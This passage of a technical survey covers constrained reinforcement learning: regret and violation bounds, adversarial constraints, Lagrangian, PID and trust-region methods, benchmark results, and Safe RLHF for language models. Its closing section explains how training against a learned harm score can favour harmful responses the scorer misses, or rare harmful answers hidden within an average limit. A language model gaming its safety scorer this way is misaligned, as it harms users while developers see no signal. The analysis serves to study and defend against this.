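| Yu and colleagues, May 2026 | Weakly communicating, linear | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | Yes |
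| Yu and colleagues, September 2026 | Weakly communicating | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | Yes |

Which regret bound is smaller depends heavily on the size of the problem. With 10 states, 4 actions, spans of 1 and $\rho=0.4$, the new bound is about $3{,}400\sqrt T$. The efficient block method's bound is about $15\,T^{2/3}$, which is smaller for the first 150 trillion steps.

The algorithm is "efficient" only in the sense that its computation grows polynomially with $T$. It takes on the order of $S^2AT^{5/2}$ operations, because the grid for $z$ has about $4T^{3/2}$ values. The bound of $3{,}400\sqrt T$ drops below the trivial limit of $T$ after about 12 million steps, by which point the algorithm would have performed about $2\times10^{20}$ operations.

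The experimental results are more favourable than the bounds. Yu and colleagues ran ten trials of 32,000 steps on a chain of states where the rewarding action lowers the utility. The new method's regret and violation both grew sublinearly and were lower than those of the May algorithm. Violation grew linearly for both Ghosh's efficient method and Chen's block method, and Chen's method earned more than the best constrained policy as a result. Its violation probably grew linearly because of the allowance of one span per block. With 10 states and 4 actions, the formula would give blocks of only five steps in a run of this length, so the allowance would hardly ever run out. The new method's regret and violation also stayed sublinear when the exploration bonus was scaled down, whereas each of the other methods had linear regret or violation at some scale.

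All these results bound weak violation, which lets surpluses offset shortfalls. This suits a limit on average power, and Agarwal and colleagues accept such offsetting for a long-run average, though they criticise it between episodes. But because the penalty is zero whenever $z$ is negative, the agent can use up any surplus. In the two-action example, an agent with a surplus of 1,000 could play fast 1,666 times in a row without a penalty, and the total would never show a violation.

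## Rewards and constraints that change between episodes

An agent that bids for advertising space faces competitors who change their bids, so the same bid may win many customers one day and few the next. Most of the methods so far assume that an action's expected reward and utility are the same in every episode. Theorists drop this assumption by imagining an adversary who chooses new rewards or utilities before each episode, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. A guarantee against an adversary holds for every possible sequence of choices, even those with no statistical pattern.

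### Changing rewards with stable constraints

Let $r_k$ be the reward function in episode $k$. The comparator $\pi^*$ is now the best fixed policy in hindsight, which maximises the total reward over all $K$ episodes subject to $V_g^\pi\ge b$:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V_{r_k}^{\pi^*}-V_{r_k}^{\pi_k}\big).$$

OptCMDP plans with the average of past rewards, which an adversary can exploit. Suppose that in the two-action example careful still gives a reward of 0.4, but fast gives 0.6 in the first episode and then alternates between 0 and 0.8. The average for fast is above 0.4 before each episode in which fast gives 0, so an agent that plans with these averages plays fast as often as the constraint allows. The average is below 0.4 before each episode in which fast gives 0.8, so the agent never plays fast in those episodes. It earns 0.32 per episode, while any fixed policy earns about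 0.4.

The remedy is to change the policy only slightly after each episode. *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2020) combines this idea with a confidence set for the unknown transitions. After each episode, the agent sees the reward and utility of every state and action, including those it did not visit. The utilities may vary at random but must come from one fixed distribution.

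Before episode $k$, the agent chooses the occupancy measure $q_k$ that maximises

$$\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\big(w\,r_{k-1,h}(s,a)+\lambda_{k-1}\,g_{k-1,h}(s,a)\big)-\alpha\,D(q,\tilde q_{k-1})$$

over all occupancy measures that some plausible transition model allows. Here $D$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\tilde q_{k-1}$ is the previous occupancy measure mixed with a $1/K$ share of a uniform one. The agent then updates the multiplier with the latest utilities it has seen:

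$$\lambda_k=\Big[\lambda_{k-1}+b-\sum_{h,s,a}q_{k,h}(s,a)\,g_{k-1,h}(s,a)\Big]_+ .$$

The settings are $w=H\sqrt K$ and $\alpha=HK$. In the alternating example with 10,000 episodes, one episode's rewards change the log-odds of playing fast by 0.004 and the next episode's rewards reverse the change, so the adversary gains almost nothing by alternating.

The optimal multiplier changes with the rewards. Qiu and colleagues assume that the optimal multipliers for the average rewards of any $\sqrt K$ consecutive episodes share a bound, a weaker condition than Slater's. If $\lambda$ rises far above the level this implies, it tends to fall over the next $\sqrt K$ episodes, so it stays of order $\sqrt K$. The violation is at most the final $\lambda$ plus the total movement of the occupancy measures, because each update pairs a new policy with the previous episode's utilities. The agent limits this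 movement by revising its confidence set only when visits to some state-action pair have doubled.

Regret and weak violation are both of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this is $8{,}000\sqrt K$, the same as for OptCMDP with stable rewards. OptCMDP's result is slightly stronger, though, because it uses only the rewards on its own path and also bounds strong violation. S-OPS, which mixes new policies with a safe baseline, later achieved order $\sqrt K$ with adversarial rewards that the agent observes only along its path.

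Progress on problems with too many states to count came only in 2026. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) covers environments whose transitions are a weighted mixture of known models, with a constraint the agent knows in advance. For linear CMDPs, *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) proved the first sublinear bounds, of order $K^{3/4}$ for both regret and violation. That October, *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* reduced both bounds to order $\sqrt K$ with a model-free method that stays efficient when the number of states is very large.

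### Why changing constraints are harder

If the utilities also change, and the best fixed policy only has to meet the threshold on average over all episodes, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than $K$.

The two-action example shows why. Fast pays 1, careful pays 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6 throughout 10,000 episodes. The utilities change after episode 4,000, in one of two ways:

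| | First 4,000 episodes | Last 6,000, case A | Last 6,000, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of fast | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Utility of careful | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

In case A, always playing fast has an average utility of exactly 0.6, so the best fixed policy earns 1 per episode. In case B, the last 6,000 episodes have no surplus. The best fixed policy must play careful with probability 0.6 and earns 0.64.

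During the first 4,000 episodes the agent can't tell which case it is in. If it plays careful $x$ times in that period, its regret in case A is at least $0.6x$. Its violation in case B is $0.6(4{,}000-x)-0.4x=2{,}400-x$, which it can't reduce later. Both numbers equal 900 when $x=1{,}500$, and any other choice makes one of them larger. These figures scale with the number of episodes, so the agent always risks regret or violation of 9 per cent of $K$. Raising the utility of careful to 0.7 in case B would let the agent recover at most 600, too little to change the conclusion.

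*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved the result for a repeated game with a single state. The agent picks a row, the opponent picks a column, and the agent's average penalty must not exceed zero. The first row always gives a reward of 1, and its penalty is −1 in the first column and 1 in the second. The second row gives a reward of 0 or −1, and its penalty is always −1.

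The opponent plays the second column until the agent has chosen the first row at most three quarters of the time, then plays the first column for the same number of rounds. If the agent's share of first-row choices never falls that low, its average penalty ends up above zero. If it does, both columns have appeared equally often by the end of the cycle, so always playing the first row would have met the constraint and earned an average of 1 per round. The agent has earned an average of at most 7/8, and the opponent can repeat the cycle forever.

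Mannor and colleagues also found the highest target an agent can reach when there is one constraint. In this game, this target is $1-q$, where $q$ is the fraction of rounds in which the opponent plays the second column. At $q=0.5$, the agent can secure only 0.5, half of what the best fixed policy earns.

### Settling for a fraction of the best reward

One response is to keep violation small and guarantee only part of the best reward. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2023) does this for CMDPs. "Best of both worlds" means that the same algorithm handles both stable and adversarial constraints without being told which kind it faces.

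Under adversarial constraints, the margin $\rho$ is the largest surplus that a fixed policy can keep in every episode. An agent that follows this safest policy with probability $H/(\rho+H)$ and the best fixed policy otherwise meets the constraint in every episode. The best policy can fall short by at most $H$, and the safest policy's surplus covers this on average. The mixture earns at least a fraction

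$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+H}$$

of the best reward, and the algorithm guarantees the same fraction up to an error of order $\sqrt K$.

This fraction is small for long episodes, for example under 5 per cent with $H=20$ and $\rho=1$. In case A above, $\rho=0.4$ and the guarantee is 2/7 of the best reward, or about 0.29 per episode, which is less than the 0.4 earned by always playing careful. The guarantee is still useful because it does not require knowing in advance which policy is safe.

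The algorithm uses ordinary primal-dual updates, but it is hard to keep the multiplier bounded when the agent doesn't know $\rho$. Germano and colleagues require both the policy updates and the multiplier updates to do nearly as well as any fixed choice over every interval of consecutive episodes. If the multiplier grew very large during some interval, the policies in that interval would have fallen short of the constraint. The safest policy would have scored far better at such a large multiplier, which contradicts the guarantee for the policy updates. A guarantee for only the whole run would not rule this out, because good results in other episodes could offset the bad ones.

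Germano's agent must see all rewards and utilities after each episode and solve a convex problem before the next. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) removed both requirements with PDB-PS, which updates the policy state by state from what the agent saw along its path. After each update, PDB-PS mixes in a little uniform randomness, as OPDOP does. This mixing makes possible the guarantee over every interval.

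With $m$ constraints, PDB-PS keeps the multipliers below $\Lambda=112mH^2/\rho^2$. This gives bounds of order $\Lambda\sqrt K$ on regret under stable constraints and on weak violation under either kind of constraint. In the original two-action example, $\Lambda$ is 700, although the best multiplier is 0.6. The $\sqrt K$ bounds apply only once $K^{1/4}$ reaches $\Lambda$, which takes 240 billion episodes in this example. With fewer episodes, the bounds for stable constraints are of order $K^{3/4}$.

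### A comparator that is safe in every episode

The agent can also match the full reward of a more restricted policy. Stradi and colleagues show that if $\pi^*$ must meet the constraint in each episode separately, PDB-PS has regret and violation of order $\sqrt K$ under adversarial constraints too. In case A, this comparator plays careful with probability 0.6 and earns 0.64 instead of 1. The agent therefore no longer has to rely on a later surplus that may not occur.

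*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* uses the same comparator to extend its $\sqrt K$ bound on strong violation to adversarial constraints. The penalty for a shortfall grows exponentially with the multiplier. This does not affect the comparison, because a policy that never falls short incurs no penalty, however large the weight. The agent must see the full table of costs after each episode.

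A single unusual episode can make this comparator much worse. If, in one episode out of 10,000, careful had a utility of only 0.6 and fast had a utility of 0, the comparator would have to play careful all the time, and its reward would drop from 0.64 to 0.4 per episode.

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a compromise for problems without states, requiring the comparator to meet its budget over shorter time windows. A one-month window would be natural for an advertiser with a monthly budget.

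### Measuring how much the constraints change

Adversarial constraints are a worst case, and real ones may be stable in all but a few episodes. *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* (Stradi et al., 2025) therefore gives bounds that worsen gradually as the environment becomes less stable. An earlier version, *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), defines the corruption $C$ by summing, over episodes, the distance between the expected rewards and the fixed values that fit them best, doing the same for the utilities, and taking the larger total.

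Regret and strong violation are of order $\sqrt K+C$. If the utility of fast changes from 0 to 1 in 50 episodes out of 10,000, $C$ is at most 50, which is less than $\sqrt K=100$. In cases A and B, $C$ is 4,000, or 40 per cent of $K$, so the bound is too large to be useful, as the impossibility result implies.

When $C$ is known, the agent can widen the confidence range of an action with $n$ visits by $C/n$, the most that the corrupted episodes can shift the action's average. When $C$ is unknown, the method runs several copies of the algorithm with different guesses for $C$ and learns which copy to follow.

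This bound is too loose because $C$ also counts changes in the rewards. If the rewards change constantly but the constraints are stable, $C$ can be proportional to $K$, even though Qiu's method achieves order $\sqrt K$. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) counts only changes in the constraints, for problems with a single state. Regret and strong violation are again of order $\sqrt K+C$ if the agent sees the utility of every action. If it sees only the utility of the action it took, the regret bound rises to $\sqrt K+C\sqrt K$, which is useless once $C$ reaches $\sqrt K$.

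Other work on non-stationary CMDPs, including papers by Ding and Lavaei and by Wei and colleagues, uses total variation, the sum of the changes from one episode to the next, and lets the transitions change too. Total variation can differ greatly from corruption. The single switch in case A changes one utility by 1, so the total variation is 1, while the corruption is 4,000. Small total variation doesn't avoid the impossibility result, because these papers compare the agent with the best policy for each episode's own constraint. In case A that comparator earns 0.64 at first and 1 after the switch, and it never uses a later surplus to offset an earlier violation.

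### WC-OPS: dropping the Slater condition

PDB-PS has weaker bounds when the margin is small because its multiplier may have to become very large. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, first released in 2025, avoids multipliers. Its algorithm, WC-OPS, keeps a set of policies that appear to meet the constraint and takes a small mirror-descent step within that set after each episode.

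The set depends on the estimated utilities, which the agent at first computes as plain averages with an optimistic bonus, as OptCMDP does. If its total constraint violation exceeds a limit of order $\sqrt k$ after $k$ episodes, which is very unlikely under stable constraints, the agent gives recent observations more weight. The newest observation of an action with $n$ visits then gets weight $(1+\Gamma)/n$ instead of $1/n$, where $\Gamma$ is the excess over the limit, up to a cap.

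Suppose an action had a utility of 1 on its first 99 visits and 0 on every visit since. A plain average takes 67 more visits to drop below 0.6, while the estimate with $\Gamma=9$ takes five.

The rewards are adversarial, and the agent sees only those on its path. It corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the sum of a small constant and an upper estimate of the probability of visiting that state and action. A loss that the agent had a one in ten chance of seeing is therefore multiplied by about ten.

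Under stable constraints, WC-OPS has the $\sqrt K$ bounds mentioned earlier. Under adversarial constraints, its weak violation is also of order $\sqrt K$, and the bound does not depend on a margin. The margin affects only the agent's reward guarantee. Let $\mu$ be the largest surplus per step that some policy maintains at every state and action it visits, in every episode. The agent earns at least a fraction $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the best reward achievable without constraints, up to an error of order $\sqrt K$.

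This margin is stricter than $\rho$ because a surplus at one step can't make up for a shortfall at another. A policy that passes through even one state with no surplus has $\mu=0$, and if every policy passes through such a state, the guarantee gives no useful lower bound on reward. The two margins can differ even when an episode has only one step. If two actions have surpluses of 0.4 and 0 that swap after every episode, playing each half the time gives $\rho=0.2$, but $\mu=0$. In case A both margins are 0.4, so WC-OPS and PDB-PS guarantee the same 2/7 of the best reward.

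The table omits logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. "Best safe reward" means the reward of the best policy that meets the constraint in every episode.

| Method | Regret, stable constraints | Violation, stable constraints | Reward secured, adversarial constraints | Violation, adversarial constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ (weak) | No guarantee | No guarantee |
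| PDB-PS | $\sqrt K/\rho^2$ or $K^{3/4}$ | $\sqrt K/\rho^2$ or $K^{3/4}$ (weak) | $\rho/(\rho+H)$ of the best, or the best safe reward | $\sqrt K/\rho^2$ (weak) |
| *An Optimistic Algorithm* | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ (strong) | Best safe reward | $\sqrt K$ (strong) |
| WC-OPS | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ (strong) | $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the unconstrained best | $\sqrt K$ (weak) |

The regret bound for WC-OPS depends strongly on the number of states. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it is about 1.6 million $\sqrt K$, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with $8{,}000\sqrt K$ for OptCMDP. In the main experiment, a synthetic problem with stable rewards and constraints, WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP, which suggests that the gap between the bounds comes largely from the analysis. WC-OPS also had clearly less constraint violation than OptCMDP, while OptPrimalDual-CMDP had higher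 regret than either.

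## Constrained learning with neural networks

A walking robot's state can include dozens of joint angles and velocities, too many for a table of states, and engineers rarely know a short list of features that describes the robot's motion exactly. They usually represent the policy as a neural network that maps the state to a probability distribution over actions, and improve it with gradient steps. They can still use the Lagrange multiplier, but the earlier guarantees no longer hold, because gradient steps can end at a poor local optimum, the value estimates have no confidence ranges, and the agent explores mainly through the randomness of its policy. The evidence for these methods therefore comes from experiments.

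Most of the experiments cap the expected total cost $V_c^\pi$ at $\ell$ instead of setting a threshold on the utility. A step might cost 1 if the robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise.

### A Lagrangian policy-gradient loop

PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reward-only algorithm. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, set out a loop that reduces to PPO-Lagrangian when their own correction is switched off. Each iteration has four steps:

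1. The agent follows its current policy for many episodes and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. The average total cost per episode is its estimate $\hat V_c$.
2. It estimates two advantages for each action it took. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the amount by which the action's expected total reward exceeds the policy's average in that state, and the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the same for cost. Two further networks predict the averages, and the agent compares these predictions with what followed each action.
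3. It takes several gradient steps that make actions more likely if $A_r-\lambda A_c$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 10 per cent, in one iteration.
4. It updates the multiplier to $\lambda\leftarrow[\lambda+\eta(\hat V_c-\ell)]_+$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

In the two-action example, fast has a cost of 1, careful has a cost of 0 and the cost limit is 0.4. If the policy plays each action half the time, fast has a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.3 when $\lambda=0$, so the update makes fast more likely, but it is −0.2 when $\lambda=1$, so the update makes fast less likely. If 55 of the 100 episodes in a batch used fast, the estimated cost is 0.55, and a step size of 0.1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.015.

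Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) is a closely related method that trains a single value network on the combined reward, so the network is out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore keep separate networks for reward and cost, so that a new $\lambda$ takes effect at once. They also divide the weighted sum by $1+\lambda$, because a large $\lambda$ would otherwise change the policy drastically. Earlier convergence proofs require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may then use many policies that break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

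### Constrained Policy Optimization

An earlier method works without a learned multiplier. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose each new policy by solving a small constrained problem. The new policy $\pi$ maximises the average reward advantage subject to

$$V_c^{\pi_k}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le \ell\qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline{\text{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

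The states in the expectation come from runs of the current policy $\pi_k$, and the actions come from the candidate $\pi$, so the agent can assess a candidate without running it. The assessment is accurate only for policies close to $\pi_k$. The second condition therefore keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies below $\delta$, and the policies that satisfy it form the trust region.

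The exact problem is too hard to solve for a network with thousands of weights. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) therefore uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. The resulting problem has only one multiplier for each constraint and one for the trust region. CPO then shortens the step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy both the cost constraints and the trust region. If the approximate problem has no solution, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces the cost without regard to reward.

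Suppose the agent in the two-action example chooses the careful action with probability 0.5, and $\delta=0.01$. Meeting the limit requires a probability of 0.6, which is outside the trust region, so the agent takes a recovery step to about 0.57. This brings 0.6 inside the trust region, so the next update goes to 0.6 and the policy stays there. PPO-Lagrangian, starting from $\lambda=0$, would first move towards the fast action. The methods differ because CPO recalculates its multiplier at every update from the current policy's cost, whereas a learned multiplier depends on all past violations.

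Achiam and colleagues also bound how far one update can exceed the limit:

$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}\le \ell+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound holds for an exact solution of the constrained problem, which the practical algorithm only approximates. It is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=1$, it allows an excess of 1,400, although the total discounted cost cannot be above 100 if each step costs at most 1.

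In simulations with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO kept costs close to the limit throughout training. A primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end but exceeded it earlier in training. Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties. When the four-legged robot had to run in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the agents never learned to earn any reward.

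Researchers now use CPO mainly as a baseline. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods, which need no line search, did as well as CPO or better in the 2019 experiments by Ray and colleagues. CPO has also exceeded its cost limit in newer tests. Belouadah and colleagues trained it on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25, and its average costs at the end of training ranged from 25.0 to 33.3. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that CPO's costs stayed close to or above the limit during training.

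Some successors keep the trust region but change how they use it. FOCOPS (2020) needs only first-order gradients. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes the measure of distance between policies so that the trust region contains only safe ones. In theory, this guarantees safety throughout training, but in tests by Belouadah and colleagues, the method exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, with costs of up to 34.8.

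### The PID-controlled multiplier

Learned multipliers oscillate in neural-network training too, for the reasons given in the section on primal-dual learning. Stooke and colleagues approached this as a problem in control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and this reacts late because the sum takes time to build up and to run down. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost. With $\Delta_k=\hat V_{c,k}-\ell$, the multiplier is

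$$\lambda_k=\Big[K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\big[\hat V_{c,k}-\hat V_{c,k-1}\big]_+\Big]_+,\qquad I_k=\big[I_{k-1}+\Delta_k\big]_+ .$$

The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are the gains. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary method. The derivative term can act before the cost reaches the limit, and it never slows a decrease in cost because it counts only increases.

In the two-action example with gradual updates of step size $\eta$, adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ makes the policy and multiplier spiral inwards instead of circling the solution. Near the solution, their distance from it falls tenfold in about $19/\eta$ episodes, which is about one and a half times the length of a cycle without the term. Unlike regularisation, PID control ends exactly at the threshold, because the integral term keeps changing until the violation is zero.

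Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control removed most of the oscillation on a task where a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons while avoiding hazards. A much larger integral gain also removed the oscillation but lowered the final reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes and disrupted learning.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured violations over the whole of training on two driving tasks. The table compares the ordinary multiplier with the PID version for PPO and for TRPO, an older trust-region algorithm.

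| Learner and task | Share of training in violation | Average size of violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68% → 62% | 21.5 → 12.4 | 43.4 → 33.7 |
| PPO, driving to goals | 81% → 72% | 31.2 → 27.1 | 54.2 → 49.0 |
| TRPO, pushing a box | 55% → 45% | 10.5 → 7.3 | 31.0 → 25.8 |
| TRPO, driving to goals | 64% → 49% | 22.9 → 11.7 | 43.7 → 30.9 |

PID control reduced every figure, but the agents still broke the constraint for about half of training or more. For PPO, the reduction in the share of training spent in violation is also uncertain, because the standard deviation between runs was 11 to 25 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' proposed method adds a running estimate of disturbances and a target that gradually tightens towards the limit. It reduced the share to between 29 and 47 per cent in the same four comparisons.

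The gains also need tuning. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, PID control earned 6.4 on a task where a point robot drives to goals, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary multiplier, but it earned far more than the multiplier on two running tasks. Tuning is difficult partly because the right gains depend on the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the right $\lambda$ by 10, so the old gains become ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. On one task, this made learning almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

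### Reward and cost at the end of training

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward-only learner with seven constrained or penalised methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Every agent trained for 500 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The results are averages over ten training runs, with 128 test episodes for each final policy. The table lists reward, then cost, for four tasks at the easiest level.

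| Task | Reward only (PPO) | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals around hazards | 36.6 / 100.4 | 27.1 / 10.2 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 34.0 / 24.9 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
| Push a block to a goal | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.9 / 150.8 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 17.2 / 19.9 | 64.3 / 24.4 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 205.9 / 84.8 | 82.6 / 19.8 | 100.2 / 23.9 | 89.4 / 23.4 | 149.4 / 24.6 |
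| Run under a speed limit | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,221 / 1.0 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 2,416 / 14.3 | 228 / 3.1 |

The constraint reduces reward much more on some tasks than on others. On the driving task the constrained agents lose little or no reward, but on the running task PPO-Lagrangian earns less than half as much as the reward-only learner. The running task rewards speed, so the speed limit conflicts directly with the reward.

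The fixed penalty subtracts the cost from the reward, with a weight of 1 on every task. That weight is far too strict for running, where the agent uses only 1 of the 25 units allowed, and far too lenient for pushing. Across the 24 combinations of task and level, the fixed penalty met the limit in 12, PPO-Lagrangian in 23 and the reward-only learner in 3. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably but had the highest reward among safe methods in only two cases. FOCOPS had the highest in six, and P3O, which raises its penalty while the agent violates the constraint, in eight.

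These rankings depend partly on settings unrelated to safety. In a shorter test, reducing how far PPO may change action probabilities in one update, from 30 to 10 per cent, raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the pushing task from 25 to 81, well above the 50 that FOCOPS earned. The reward-only learner's score is also an unreliable upper limit on reward. On the hardest driving task it earned 25.7 at a cost of 193, while P3O earned 56.0 at a cost of 23.5. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so the reward-only learner must have been far from the best policy.

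Results also vary by chance between training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95 per cent confidence interval typically extended 40 per cent either side of the mean with three runs and 22 per cent with five, the number used in many papers, including *CSPO*. Learning from camera images is harder still. On five of the eight tasks, no method, constrained or not, learned a meaningful policy from images.

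### Costs during training

The costs in that table come from final policies, so they don't show how safe the methods were during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this for four methods at the easiest level by averaging the excess cost over all of training. On the running task, PPO-Lagrangian, PID and P3O all exceeded the limit during training, although their final policies met it. P3O's average excess on that task was greater than the limit itself, which was 25. On every task where PID or PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit during training, PID exceeded it by less.

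*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares three learners on a four-legged robot with a speed limit. A learner trained only on reward reached a reward of 5,978 at a cost of 958. PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of 3,206 and ended with an average cost of 22.5, under the cost limit of 25, but in a repeat run logged throughout training, its cost exceeded the limit in 39 per cent of updates. The paper's own method, SDLA, reached a reward of 3,200 at a cost of 19.7 and exceeded the cost limit in 7 per cent of updates.

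SDLA calculates $\lambda$ directly from each batch of runs and starts to penalise costs before they reach the limit. If every run in the batch has the same cost $c$, the multiplier under the standard settings is $0.1\,(2c-25)$, capped at 10, so it is positive once $c$ exceeds 12.5. But if the task needs a multiplier of 1, the cost settles at 17.5 and the agent leaves part of its budget unused. If the task needs 4, the cost settles at 32.5, which breaks the constraint. Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA finds the best policy only if one setting matches the optimal multiplier, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Their proof covers only problems with finitely many states.

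Some measures of constraint violation during training leave out the most dangerous period, the start, when the agent knows least about the hazards. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, report how often each method violates the limit, but exclude the first 30 per cent of training.

An engineer who wants no violations might set the cost limit to zero, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) does when it tests ten existing methods. Costs are never negative, so no policy can then stay strictly below the limit, and the Slater margin is zero. An ordinary multiplier also never decreases, because no batch can have a cost below the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating a Lagrangian method as a hard safety filter and adds that physical systems often need separate safeguards during both training and use.

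### Fine-tuning language models

Developers use the same approach to make a language model helpful without making it harmful. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. Safe RLHF separates the two aims. One learned model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a helpfulness score $r(x,y)$, and another gives it a harm score $c(x,y)$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the problem as

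$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\ell .$$

Both expectations are over the training prompts and the model's responses to them. The divergence term, with weight $\beta$, keeps the model close to the one it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that it doesn't drift into odd text that happens to score well. Training then follows the loop above, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes. PPO updates the language model on $r-\lambda c$, and $\lambda$ rises when the average harm score exceeds the limit.

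Dai and colleagues, who introduced Safe RLHF, compared it with training under seven fixed weights on the harm score, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, did better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier did. This suggests that changing the weight during training helps, but a fixed weight between 1 and 2, which they didn't test, might work as well.

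The limit applies to an average over prompts, so a model can meet it while responding harmfully to every prompt of a rare kind. Suppose the harm score is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the limit is 0.01, and one training prompt in 200 asks for help with making a weapon. A model that answers all of these requests and is harmless otherwise has an average score of 0.005, which is below the limit, so $\lambda$ does not rise. If such requests make up a fifth of the prompts after release, a fifth of the responses will be harmful. Allowing negative scores makes this worse, because very safe answers to ordinary questions can then offset dangerous ones.

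Several successors replace the average constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment*, HC-RLHF (Chittepu and colleagues, 2025) requires a probabilistic safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026), from the same group, constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a constraint for each training example, so one response can't make up for another. These constraints cover only the training examples, so a new kind of request may still get a harmful answer. Other successors change the training method. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts how it generates text.

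Errors in a learned harm score also affect every method that relies on it. If the harm model misses a random fifth of harmful responses, a measured rate of 1 per cent means a true rate of 1.25 per cent. But the misses don't stay random during training, which favours responses that score high on helpfulness and low on harm, including harmful responses that the harm model fails to recognise. If the harm model can't recognise harmful requests in some language, for example, it scores responses to them as harmless, and a stricter limit doesn't help.

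False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the harm model flags 2 per cent of responses whatever the language model writes, no policy can meet a limit of 1 per cent. The multiplier $\lambda$ then keeps rising, up to its cap if it has one, and the language model becomes less and less helpful without ever meeting the limit. A developer would notice the rise in $\lambda$. Missed harm produces no such signal in the training data, so finding it takes independent checks, such as people reviewing a sample of new responses.
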